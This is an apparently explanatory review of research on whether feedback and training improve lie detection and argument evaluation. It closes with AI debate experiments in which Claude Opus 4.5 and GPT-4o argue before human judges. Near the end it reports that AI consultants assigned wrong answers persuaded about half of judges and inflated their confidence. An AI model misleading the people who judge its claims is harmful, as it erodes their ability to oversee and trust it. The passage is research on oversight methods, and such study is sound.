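Experimenters can use bogus feedback, like bogus courses, to separate the effect of learning from the effect of effort. They tell people that they were right or wrong regardless of how they actually did, so people learn nothing about which cues are accurate but still feel that someone is checking their work. Suppose judges score 54% without feedback, 57% with bogus feedback and 60% with accurate feedback. Effort would then account for the first three percentage points and learning for the other three. This split is only approximate, because bogus feedback could also teach people false cues and so hide some of the benefit of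 trying harder.

### What the experiments found

Hauch and colleagues found only four studies that compared accurate outcome feedback with no training. The studies had 712 judges in total, and the average effect was 0.189, or about two percentage points on a test of 20 statements. Most of that effect came from a 1985 study by Zuckerman, Koestner and Colella, which had an effect of 0.692. Without it, the average fell to 0.062, which is less than one percentage point and too small to distinguish from zero.

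Feedback seems to help less with lie detection than it usually does with other tasks. In a 1996 meta-analysis of 607 effects of feedback on tasks of all kinds, Kluger and DeNisi found that it improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, although nearly a third of the effects were negative.

The average for bogus feedback and bogus courses was 0.153, almost as large as the 0.189 for accurate feedback, but it also depended on one study. It fell to 0.032 without the last of Levine's experiments with bogus courses. Both improvements are so small that we can't tell from these averages whether effort or learning produced them.

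A more recent experiment, larger than most, also found no benefit. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In its last round, two contestants talk for about 20 seconds and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize, which averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

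People watched 20 contestants and predicted what each would do. After each prediction, 159 of them were told what the contestant had chosen, while 52 others in the same round of the experiment were not told. The two groups were about equally accurate. Across all participants who had no help from an algorithm, 53.5% of predictions were correct, close to the usual figure for lie detection.

An experiment of this size would probably have detected a gain of five percentage points, but could easily have missed a gain of two. The comparison also averages over all 20 predictions, including the first, which feedback can't have helped. If people improved only towards the end, the average would understate their improvement.

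### Parole officers and students

Porter, Woodworth and Birt got the most encouraging result when they tested 32 Canadian parole officers during a two-day course in lie detection. On the first day, the officers judged six videos before training and six afterwards. Five weeks later, 20 of them returned and did the same with 12 new videos. Half the speakers in each set of 12 had made up the personal experience they described.

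The officers and three groups of students watched the same 24 videos. One group of students got feedback after each judgement, another got feedback and information about cues, and a control group got neither. At first every group scored at or below chance. The officers' accuracy rose from 40.4% to 76.7% by the last six videos, on which the control group scored 62.5%. Overall, the officers and both groups of students who got feedback became more accurate than the control group.

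The officers' 36-point gain is much too large an estimate of the course's effect. The control group improved by at least 12 points without any training, so the last videos may have been easier, or practice alone may have helped. A better estimate is the 14-point gap between the officers and the control students at the end. Even that gap is based on only six videos, so a single answer changes a person's score by 17 points. It also includes only the 20 officers who returned, who may have been the most motivated, and it compares officers with students rather than randomly assigned groups.

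Hauch and colleagues recalculated how much trained groups gained compared with untrained groups in six studies with this kind of design, and the lowest result, −1.11, came from this experiment. By that measure, at least one trained group must have improved much less than the control group. This is another reason to doubt the original conclusion, unless the result depends on which sets of six videos count as the "before" and "after" tests.

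### When trying harder makes people worse

Stephen Porter, McCabe and two colleagues later tested bogus feedback directly in *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?* (2007). They randomly assigned 151 people to receive accurate feedback, inaccurate feedback or none while judging 12 videotaped speakers. They also tried to make half of the people highly motivated, for example by offering money and saying that few people were good at the task.

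The highly motivated people were right only 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the others, but were more confident. They missed more lies and disbelieved honest speakers more often, so motivation seems to have made them worse at telling lies from truth. Feedback had no overall effect on accuracy, but it reduced the harm from high motivation, and inaccurate feedback did so as much as accurate feedback.

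Michael Woodworth, one of the researchers, explained this in Dalhousie University's news article about the experiment, *Detecting deception* (2007), by saying that any feedback made people reflect on their decisions. On this account, feedback helps when it slows down someone who is overconfident. Greater effort is a less likely explanation, since the people who tried hardest did worst.

Vrij and colleagues, who include Porter, cite the experiment as evidence that feedback of any kind has a modest benefit, while Hauch and colleagues say that neither kind improved accuracy. Hauch and colleagues' reading fits the overall result better, and the other is fair only for people who were highly motivated. The experiment would also often have missed an overall gain smaller than about eight points, because each person saw only 12 videos and only about 50 people received each kind of feedback.

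Other evidence suggests that a person's state of mind can affect accuracy. In *Perceived experience and police officers' ability to detect deception*, German officers and trainees judged ten suspects from a mock crime. Those whom the researchers had led to feel experienced judged more accurately, although nobody had taught them anything about lying. A group that does better after feedback may likewise have learned nothing about cues to lying.

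### Feedback and confidence

Feedback changes people's confidence more easily than their accuracy. Kim's *Cops' Lie-Detecting Delusion* describes an experiment in which 60 police officers all rated their lie-detection ability as high, even when they performed below chance. Positive feedback raised their opinion of themselves and negative feedback lowered it. The details seem to match research that the psychologist Eitan Elaad published in 2003, although Kim dates it to 2005. Kim's account is second-hand and doesn't show that either kind of feedback made the officers more accurate.

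False feedback has a similar effect on liars. In *Effects of feedback on self-assessed and actual abilities to tell lies*, 75 students rated their ability to lie more highly after being falsely told that they had escaped detection. Li and Fu (2017), in *Feedback Training Reduces People's Uncertainty in Lie Detection*, reported that feedback made judges less uncertain, which is an improvement only if they had been too uncertain before.

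Even accurate feedback can mislead people on a short test. About one in nine judges with a true accuracy of 54% will get at least 14 out of 20 statements (70%) right by luck. An officer who gets that score in a training session may conclude that the training worked, or that they have a talent for detecting lies.

Over a longer period, accurate feedback could at least teach people how often they are wrong, which they don't seem to know already. People who watched *Golden Balls* thought on average that they had predicted 56% of the choices correctly, which was only slightly too high, but those who expected to do well did no better than those who didn't. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 samples in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04.

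*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* argues that a judge's confidence can sometimes indicate accuracy. According to signal detection theory, if a judge can tell lies from truths to some extent, statements that seem very honest or very dishonest should be easier to classify than those near the cut-off between the two, so the judge should be right more often when confident. Confidence is of little help when the judge can barely tell lies from truths.

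### Do criminals learn from experience?

Prisoners may learn to detect lies from feedback outside the laboratory. In one experiment, 52 prison inmates and 52 college students watched witnesses lie or tell the truth about an event. The inmates caught more of the lies than the students did, but were no better at recognizing the truths. The researchers suggested that criminals get better feedback than students because they quickly face the consequences of being deceived or failing to deceive others.

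The experiment didn't measure how much feedback anyone had received. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the inmates had a strong tendency to call statements lies, which raises accuracy on lies whether or not a person has any skill. That tendency may not explain everything, since the inmates also scored above chance and the students didn't. But inmates differ from students in many other ways, so comparing the two groups can't show that feedback was the cause.

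Research on prisoners' beliefs about lying is mixed. Vrij and colleagues report that offenders hold more accurate beliefs about cues than other people do, and are less likely, for example, to think that liars move more. However, *Lie-Detection Biases among Male Police Interrogators, Prisoners, and Laypersons* found that prisoners shared common misconceptions about how liars behave, although they knew that pupils can widen. They also rated their own lie-detection skill about as highly as ordinary people rated theirs.

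Also, much of the feedback offenders receive is about their own lies. A burglar soon finds out whether a police officer believed an alibi. That may teach the burglar what sounds convincing, but it doesn't reveal which other people are lying.

### Why a right answer teaches so little

A judge who hears only "that was a lie" has to work out which of the speaker's many features gave the lie away. This is very hard when each cue is weak. Suppose that a certain kind of hesitation appears in 55% of lies and 45% of truths. A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting this difference, using the usual test of statistical significance, would need about 390 lies and 390 truths. The calculation is

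*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390

Here *n* is the number of lies, and the same number of truths is needed. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. An officer who learned the truth about one suspect a week would need 15 years to collect that many cases.

In a typical test of ten lies and ten truths, the hesitation has a 25% chance of appearing in more of the truths than the lies, and a 16% chance of appearing equally often in both. So one careful observer in four would see evidence that hesitation is a sign of honesty.

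Worthless cues can also look useful by chance. If a judge tracked 20 features that each appear in half of all lies and half of all truths, about two of them would still appear at least four more times in one group than in the other among these ten lies and ten truths. In this small sample, those two would look more useful than the genuine cue usually does.

People can act on a hunch without statistical significance, so they might benefit from fewer examples than a researcher would need. But the gain would be small, because someone who identified the hesitation perfectly and relied on nothing else would be right 55% of the time, one percentage point more than the average untrained person.

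Stronger cues are easier to learn. If truthful accounts are more detailed than deceptive ones by 0.55 standard deviations, a judge needs just over 50 of each kind to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more practical for a course, but still five times as many as a typical study provides. The calculation assumes that the judge measures detail consistently and remembers every score.

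Real judges do neither, and their memory can favour what they already believe. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment by Levine, Asada and Park in which people who thought a speaker had lied overestimated how much the speaker had looked away. A judge who learns from feedback that a speaker was lying may make the same mistake, and so trust a useless cue more.

### When experience does teach

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn its patterns. Nurses can learn to recognise the early signs of infection in premature babies, for example, because those signs are fairly regular and the illness soon becomes obvious. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but prices are too unpredictable for them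 to learn much from it.

Everyday lie detection meets neither condition. People seldom find out who lied to them, and the cues are weak and may change from one situation to the next. An experimenter can easily supply the missing feedback, but the cues remain just as irregular, which is why feedback helps much less with lie detection than with most tasks.

It also suggests that feedback might work when there is a clear cue. The evasive answers that Masip and colleagues' suspects gave to unexpected questions were a much clearer cue than most. Judges could learn it by seeing many such interviews and being told the right answer after each. *Producing deception detection expertise* reports an experiment that combined regular material with deliberate practice and accurate feedback, and people's accuracy improved over most of the experiment.

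### Explaining the answer

Hauch and colleagues think outcome feedback is weak because it doesn't show people what they did right or wrong. For example, a judge might disbelieve a speaker for fidgeting and giving few details. If the speaker was lying, telling the judge "correct" reinforces both reasons equally. A trainer giving cue feedback would say that the lack of detail was a good reason and the fidgeting was not.

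Research on other kinds of judgement supports this distinction. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed that research in 1989, using the lens model. They divided what they called cognitive feedback into three kinds of information: how the cues relate to the truth, how the judge uses the cues, and how well the judge's view matches reality. The first kind was the one that improved performance. Telling people which cues work seems to matter more than describing their own habits to them.

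Three studies in Hauch's collection taught people about cues from the face, body or voice and also gave them outcome feedback. The effects were 0.485, 0.541 and 1.495, all much larger than the effect of feedback alone. Hauch and colleagues considered these too different to average.

The largest effect came from a 1993 experiment by Fiedler and Walka. Their trainees learned to recognise particular cues, and a lens model analysis confirmed that they used these cues to decide who was lying. But Fiedler and Walka also taught the cues to a group that got no feedback, for which Hauch and colleagues calculated an effect of 1.360. Feedback added only about 0.14, so nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from learning the cues.

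Aldert Vrij's 1994 study of police officers found the smallest of the three effects, but Vrij and colleagues list it among the studies in which training made officers worse. The officers were taught that liars tend to move their hands and fingers less, which is the opposite of what police usually assume, and they may have trusted their own experience instead. Feedback might help by showing officers that their old rule doesn't work, even if they could never have discovered the new one by themselves.

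None of these studies gave full cue feedback. The exercise that Leder and colleagues added to *Bad News* came closer by telling players which manipulation technique each post contained. It improved their discrimination, but the result may not carry over to lie detection, because manipulation techniques are visible in the text and a lie may contain no reliable sign.

Trainers who want to give accurate feedback about cues to lying first have to measure those cues in the training material. Otherwise they may praise people for relying on a cue that usually indicates lying but indicates honesty in those videos, as three of Levine's four "valid" cues did.

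### Advice from an algorithm

Computers can learn from outcomes that people can't use. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained an algorithm on 302 *Golden Balls* contestants whose choices were known. It used measurements of their faces, voices and words, along with their age and sex and the size of the prize. It predicted 65.6% of the choices of 128 other contestants correctly, 12 percentage points more than people did.

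The algorithm had about 15 times as many right answers to learn from as the people who watched 20 clips, and it kept a record of every feature. But part of its advantage came from facts that can help predict stealing without any sign of deception in what a contestant said. Two of its most useful predictors were the size of the prize and the contestant's age, and older contestants were less likely to steal.

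Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then used the algorithm to help 393 people judge 20 videos, while another 204 judged the same videos without help. Four of the videos carried a flag marking the contestant as very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three of the four flags were right, but the researchers didn't tell people how accurate the algorithm was. Some people saw the flag before the video and others afterwards.

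| Correct predictions | No flags | Flag before video | Flag after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos flagged as likely to steal | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Videos flagged as unlikely to steal | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |

Only the 20-point gain in the top row, for people who saw the flag first, was clearly larger than chance would explain. People who had already watched the video tended to stick with their own opinion. Even those who saw the flags first were right about only 64% of the flagged videos, though they would have been right about 75% by following every flag.

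The flags are advice rather than outcome feedback, despite the word "feedback" in the paper's title. Each flag is a prediction about a contestant that people see before they decide, and it may be wrong. With outcome feedback, people learn the true answer after they decide, so it can help only with later contestants.

People who saw flags before the videos were also about three percentage points more accurate on the videos without flags. They may have learned from the flags what to look for. But they had also become more willing to predict stealing, which could raise accuracy if they had been too trusting before. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy didn't take the flags away and test people on new contestants, so the experiment can't show whether people gained any skill they could use without the flags.

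## Whether gains carry over to new people, topics and times

In *Producing deception detection expertise*, the experiment on deliberate practice, 19 students from two graduate classes watched six sets of videos over eight weeks. In the first five sets, people said whether they had cheated on an exam. The students judged each person and then learned the right answer, and their accuracy rose steadily from about 69% to about 89%. In the sixth set, people said whether they had committed a robbery staged by the researchers, and accuracy fell to 46%.

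The researchers concluded that people may be able to become experts at detecting lies, but probably only within a narrow area. On this reading, the students had learned the signs that someone had cheated on an exam, and those signs were missing or different in the robbery interviews.

The robbery interviews may also have been harder to judge than the exam interviews. The students scored 69% on the first set of exam interviews, well above the usual 54%, so those interviews must have been unusually easy. If the robbery interviews were of ordinary difficulty, the harder material would explain 15 of the 43 percentage points that the students lost. Losing the benefit of practice would explain another 20. The last eight could be bad luck, or the students could have been following cues that were now misleading. But if the robbery interviews were so hard that nobody could do better than chance, practice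 could not have helped, and the experiment is poor evidence about transfer. Testing unpractised students on the same robbery videos would have shown how hard they were, but all 19 students had practised.

Interviews about cheating can be very easy to judge when the interviewer asks good questions. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which interviewers questioned 89 students who had played a quiz with a partner. Somebody had cheated in 40 of the games. When 34 other students watched clips of the interviews, they were right 93.6% of the time about whether there had been cheating. The interviewers had obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases, and if the clips included these, the task was even easier. Either way, scoring 89% on such interviews doesn't require much expertise.

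An investigator who handles only one kind of fraud might still benefit from practising on that kind alone. But police seldom get feedback as accurate and complete as these students did.

### Learning to read one person

Judges can also learn something that works only with one speaker. In a 1984 experiment with 191 students, Zuckerman, Koestner and Alton found that feedback helped people judge further statements by the same speaker, but not statements by new speakers.

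This fits Levine and colleagues' tape, on which the two speakers behaved very differently from each other. Someone who knows how a particular person talks when honest can compare that person's next statement with that, but the knowledge is useless with a stranger. Judges usually see each speaker only once, so they can't use what they learn about that speaker, which may help explain why feedback does so little in most experiments.

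Brazilian researchers had judges sit face to face with a speaker for much longer than usual and gave them feedback after each judgement. Every judge improved, and accuracy reached 100% in some sessions. But accuracy was unstable, and the results with other speakers were inconclusive. The researchers found no consistent difference between lies and truths in the speakers' measured behaviour, although reports after the experiment suggested one.

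One possible reason for the instability is that both the judge and the speaker were learning. A speaker who keeps getting caught can start lying differently, so that the judge's best cue stops working. The experiment couldn't separate the judge's learning from the speaker's.

Feedback about one person might help a detective who questions the same informant every week, but jurors and customs officers mostly judge strangers.

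### Critical thinking and subject knowledge

People who learn to evaluate arguments have a similar problem with new subjects. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), the psychologist Daniel Willingham argues that schools should teach critical thinking separately in each subject, because nobody has a proven way to teach it as a general skill.

In the 19th century, teachers hoped that learning Latin would make pupils think logically about everything else. The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested this by comparing pupils' scores in autumn and spring, and found that taking Latin gave them no special advantage. Results for computer programming are somewhat better. A meta-analysis found that learning to program modestly improved mathematics and reasoning, among other skills, but not literacy.

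Evaluations of critical thinking courses are seldom this demanding, because they usually use the same sort of task that students practised in class. Willingham writes that when researchers have tested for transfer, they have found either no gains or modest ones that soon faded. Average gains are also larger on tests in a course's own subject, which suggests that transfer is limited.

One of Willingham's two explanations is that people don't notice that something they know applies to a new case. In one experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with a ray that would also damage the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had just read a story about rebels attacking a fortress, which had the same solution, but they still couldn't solve the medical problem. When the experimenter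 mentioned that the story might help, nearly everyone solved it.

The other explanation is that people may recognise the right principle but know too little to use it. A student may know that two groups in an experiment should be alike in every way that matters, but checking this in a memory experiment requires knowing what affects memory. Experts have the same difficulty outside their own field. Neurologists, for example, are not good at diagnosing heart patients.

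In a debate, a judge who merely fails to notice that a principle applies needs a hint, which the honest debater can give. The hint is less useful if the judge lacks the knowledge to check it, particularly when the other debater denies that it is relevant.

Willingham argues that researchers haven't identified general thinking skills, not that such skills are impossible. Some evidence suggests that a skill can carry over to a different kind of task. Motz, Fyfe and Guba (2023) had people read short claims and mark which fallacy or bias, if any, each one contained. In a randomised experiment, this practice improved performance on a critical-thinking test with open-ended questions, compared with no training and with other learning activities. The trainees had practised only by picking labels from a list, so the test required more than repeating the exercise, but it still covered the kind of reasoning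 they had practised.

### Teaching children to judge health claims

The largest trials of whether such skills last come from schools in East Africa. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2017) reports a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools, which the researchers randomly assigned to teach a new course or carry on as usual. Children aged 10 to 12 had nine 80-minute lessons, using a textbook with a comic-strip story. They learned 12 principles for judging claims about medical treatments, including that one person's experience is weak evidence and that a new or expensive treatment isn't necessarily better.

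At the end of term, the children answered 24 multiple-choice questions, two on each principle. Those who had taken the course got 62.4% right on average, compared with 43.1% for the others. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations, more than three times the average effect of lie-detection training. However, the test closely matched the lessons, and random guessing would score 39% on average, so the untaught children showed hardly any knowledge of the principles.

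Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up paper with the same main title, retested the children a year later. The same group also developed a shorter course for secondary schools, with ten 40-minute lessons on nine principles. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of three randomised trials of that course, which involved 11,344 students at 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. The table gives the share of pupils who passed.

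| Course and time of test | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, end of term | 69.0% | 26.8% |
| Primary, one year later | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| Secondary, end of term | 58.1% | 25.7% |
| Secondary, one year later | 52.6% | 28.7% |

The primary-school children who took the course did better after a year than at the end of term, but their lead over the children who hadn't taken it shrank from 42 points to 29 because those children improved even more. Nsangi and colleagues couldn't explain that improvement. The children may have learned from taking the test the first time or picked up some of the principles as they grew older, but the researchers thought both explanations unlikely.

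Chesire and colleagues calculated that secondary school students who took the course retained 88% of what they had learned, based on their pass rates at the two times after allowing for guessing. The course's advantage over ordinary schooling fell further, from 33 points to 26 after statistical adjustment, leaving about 77% of the original benefit. Both percentages are high for a course of about seven hours.

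In the primary-school trial, 38% of the children in the schools that taught the course and 55% of those in the other schools missed the follow-up test. If the missing children from the other schools had scored as well as the best of the taught children, the gap in average scores would have fallen from about 16 points to 6. A gap remains even under this unlikely assumption, so the taught children almost certainly retained something. In the secondary-school trials, 27% of students missed the later test, at similar rates in both groups.

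### From the classroom to real claims

The Ugandan children also answered two questions about a principle the course hadn't covered: an improvement that follows a treatment may have another cause. The mayor overlooked this principle in claiming that hiring police must have reduced crime. A year after the course, 36% of the taught children got both questions right, compared with 27% of the others. The course seems to have improved results slightly even on this untaught principle, by about as much as on the weakest of the principles it did teach.

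The course's benefits didn't carry over to other school subjects. Nsangi and colleagues had expected it to improve marks in science and English, but the two groups' exam results were almost the same. About a fifth of the schools supplied no marks, though including them probably wouldn't have revealed a large benefit.

For a more realistic test in the secondary-school trials, Chesire and colleagues asked ten students from each school to write down a health claim they had come across in the past week, say what it was based on and judge whether it was reliable. Among the students who got the earlier steps right, 62% of those who had taken the course judged the claim's reliability correctly, compared with 42% of those who had not.

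Those percentages leave out everyone who failed an earlier step, so they no longer compare the original randomly assigned groups. Among all the students asked, about 23% of the taught group and 12% of the untaught group got every step right. The course nearly doubled the success rate, but more than three-quarters of the students who took it still didn't successfully evaluate a claim from their own lives.

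There was little sign that the lessons changed students' decisions. When students explained why they would or would not follow the health advice, 84% of the taught group and 90% of the untaught group relied on personal experience, a difference that could have been due to chance. Half of the teachers also noticed students believing claims that the lessons had used as examples of unreliable ones, apparently because the students remembered the claims but forgot what was wrong with them.

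Some of the apparent gain may also come from increased suspicion, since most of the principles are reasons to doubt a claim. When Nsangi and colleagues asked children about a claim they had recently heard, "not very sure" could count as a suitable answer whatever the claim was based on, provided the child gave the right reason, but "very sure" could count only if the claim came from a study comparing treatments. This scoring would have favored a child who had become suspicious of everything.

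### A college course, sixteen months later

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested for this kind of suspicion. They compared 113 American students who took a one-semester critical-thinking course with 284 who took other philosophy courses at the same university. The critical-thinking course taught students to avoid five mistakes, including the sunk cost fallacy, which is letting money they can't get back influence a decision.

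The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets spots the next day and blames the chocolate. Once the students had agreed that this was bad reasoning, the teacher spent the rest of the semester giving them harder cases, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. The teacher mixed cases for different rules together, so students had to work out which rule applied. When they missed the rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

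In the test, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated how much reason the facts gave them to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). Most of the conclusions rested on one of the mistakes, but two were reasonable. Sixteen months after the course, 94 of the students took a new version with different questions:

| Type of argument | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a correlation as proof of a cause | 3.39 | 4.98 |
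| Ignores that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Counts money or effort already lost | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Ignores better alternatives | 2.32 | 4.95 |
| Reasonable argument about a cause | 3.68 | 4.17 |
| Reasonable argument for an action | 5.57 | 6.27 |

The trained students rated the bad arguments much lower than the untrained students did, but they also rated the reasonable ones slightly lower, by 0.49 and 0.70 points. If they had simply become more suspicious and lowered all their ratings by that much, this would account for about 30% of their advantage on the matching bad arguments (the first and fourth rows). The rest seems to come from a better ability to tell good arguments from bad. The course made no clear difference to the fifth mistake, the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of bad luck to make good luck more likely), but students had mostly avoided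 it from the start.

These results are among the best evidence that people can keep an argument-evaluation skill for more than a year and use it on new questions. However, the students chose their own courses, and only 28 of the 113 trained students took the final test. Bishop and colleagues used only one question to test for each mistake, always in the same format, and one of the researchers had taught the course. Recognising the format and remembering the teacher might prompt former students to apply the rules on the test, but they might forget to apply them when reading the news.

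### Training against biases

Other researchers have tried to reduce biases with much shorter training, often through computer games. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for experiments that tested people at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic situation unlike the training, and found only 12 suitable papers. Many of the benefits lasted eight to 12 weeks, the longest anyone had checked, and games generally worked better than videos.

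Only one of the 12 papers, by Sellier and colleagues, tested far transfer. It used a game that taught students, among other things, to look for evidence against their first idea. Students also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without being told it was connected to the game. Those who had already played the game, up to 52 days earlier, were 19% less likely than the others to choose the inferior answer that fitted their initial idea.

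Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned a trick for testing ideas and were no less biased in general. That distinction matters to a psychologist studying how biases work, but getting people to use a trick unprompted on an unrelated problem seven weeks later would be quite an achievement for someone training judges. Still, this is one experiment with 290 people, and Korteling and colleagues reasonably conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

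Other results are less encouraging. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, 2015) taught people to recognise the same bias in different situations. Korteling and colleagues report that four weeks later, the trainees had improved on a combined score for four statistical biases, but not clearly on any single bias. The students who took the short bias course mentioned earlier were no better than others at evaluating arguments.

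The largest synthesis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), pooled 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the research, the team describes the effects as modest even when the training worked.

### What helps a skill carry over

Some teaching methods seem to help people use what they know in new situations. Willingham describes an experiment in which business students read two stories, one about companies with a shipping problem and the other about friends planning a holiday. The same type of contract resolved a difficult negotiation in both stories. Two weeks later, students who had to compare the stories were more likely to use that type of contract on a new problem than students who had only read them. Comparing the stories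 presumably made it easier to see what they had in common.

Knowing what each step of a method is for also helps. Students who memorise the steps for working out how long two people need to paint a house get stuck if a quarter of it is already painted. If they have learned that one step finds how much each person paints in an hour, they can adapt.

Repetition probably helps too. Korteling and colleagues count four papers on repeated play. In three of them, people who played a game twice reduced their biases more than people who played once, though often only for some of the biases. One of the researchers behind the 2025 synthesis also told the University of Queensland (2025) that training on a range of biases had helped most.

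These comparisons involve few experiments, and most measured performance within weeks. There is even less evidence on what makes a skill last for years. Gains from the Ugandan primary-school course may have lasted better than those from the secondary-school one because the primary course was longer (about 12 hours against seven) and gave each child an exercise book. But the primary pupils were also younger and took a different test. Willingham recommends three to five years of practice for any skill that students should keep, because within three years they forget about half of what they learn in half a school year. Nobody has reported testing the East African children again three years later, so their one-year results don't contradict this.

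Lie-detection trainers could borrow the idea of varied practice by showing trainees a mixture of exam cheats, thieves and people inventing alibis. The students in the eight-week experiment practised on only one kind of lie, so we don't know whether a mixture would have prepared them for the robbery videos. A mixture would help only if the lies shared a cue. The students who compared the stories about shipping and holidays could find the same contract in both, but a cue that gives away an exam cheat may not appear when a thief lies.

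## How well people judge debates and which mistakes training could remove

The newest evidence on how well people judge debates comes from five experiments with 507 people, which Carro and colleagues reported in October 2026. In their main debate experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten little-known technologies, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. They chose once before and once after reading a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. One true statement was that the United States held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights by banning them in the 1970s. The false alternative was that the government had paid for research into such flights and then lost interest because they weren't viable.

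Among the 92 people in the debate group, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way, which chance would rarely produce. But the group had started out worse than guessing, so it had more mistakes to correct than the 80 people who talked to a single AI consultant, who started at 51.3%. Afterwards the consultancy group was at 48.8%, about nine points behind the debate group, but chance could easily produce a gap that size between groups this small. The debate group's 57.6% is also too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

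In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so their answers can be added to those of the first 92 for a steadier estimate. Across all of these roughly 320 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of ten points is more believable than one of 16, and with this many people the final accuracy is clearly better than guessing.

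Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 other people read a debate about one point and then answer a question about a different point about the same technology. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the question after it.

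The p-value for this result is 1.0, the highest possible, because of a strict correction for running many tests. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, so the result is less damning than a p-value of 1.0 would normally be. Because the two questions were different, the researchers tested whether 58.4% was better than guessing, not whether accuracy had risen. The uncertainty range runs from 49% to 67%, so the benefit could be zero or large. The final score was almost the same as in the first debate group, but with so few people the true difference could be 13 points in either direction.

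Even a clear result would not have shown that anyone became better at judging debates. Someone who learns from a debate that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact to answer a question about a crash, but might be no better at judging a debate about nuclear fusion.

### Debates about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject people argue about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued for and against the claim, citing scientific sources. In others, a single copy acted as a consultant. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

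Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. The sceptics gained about as much from debate as the others did, but they also gained from consultancy, and the difference between the two methods for them could have been due to chance. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% after talking to a consultant.

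When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, it persuaded judges who had started with the right one 51% of the time. It was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, convincing 75% of judges who had started with the wrong one.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the same kind of squared error score as the Good Judgment Project. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after talking to a consultant they would have done better by always answering 50%. Even the score after debate isn't good, since a judge who was right 70% of the time and said "70%" about every claim would have scored 0.21. Judges were most overconfident when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

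Carro and colleagues saw something similar. After a consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy didn't improve at all.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Both experiments took their comparison with consultancy from a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, which used science-fiction stories and is still the most informative about how judges go wrong. All 19 participants worked for New York University at the time, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team and six members of the research team. They took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge saw only about 3.5% of the story in a typical debate.

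After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then chose whether to stop or hear another round. The score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% gets −1 before the charge for extra rounds. Saying 99% gets almost 0 if the answer is right and −6.6 if it is wrong. With this formula, judges get their best average score by reporting what they really believe.

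One of the debates the researchers published was about why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans. Debater A said he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own scheme, and Debater B said he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. After the first round, the judge gave A only a 30% chance of being right, complaining that A's evidence didn't mention weapons. A pointed out that it did, and the judge apologised and moved to 60%. In the third round, A quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and B had no answer to it. The judge finished 99% confident in A, who was correct. The two extra rounds lowered the judge's score by 0.1 points, but if the judge had stopped after the first, they would have had the wrong answer and a score of about −1.7.

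Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

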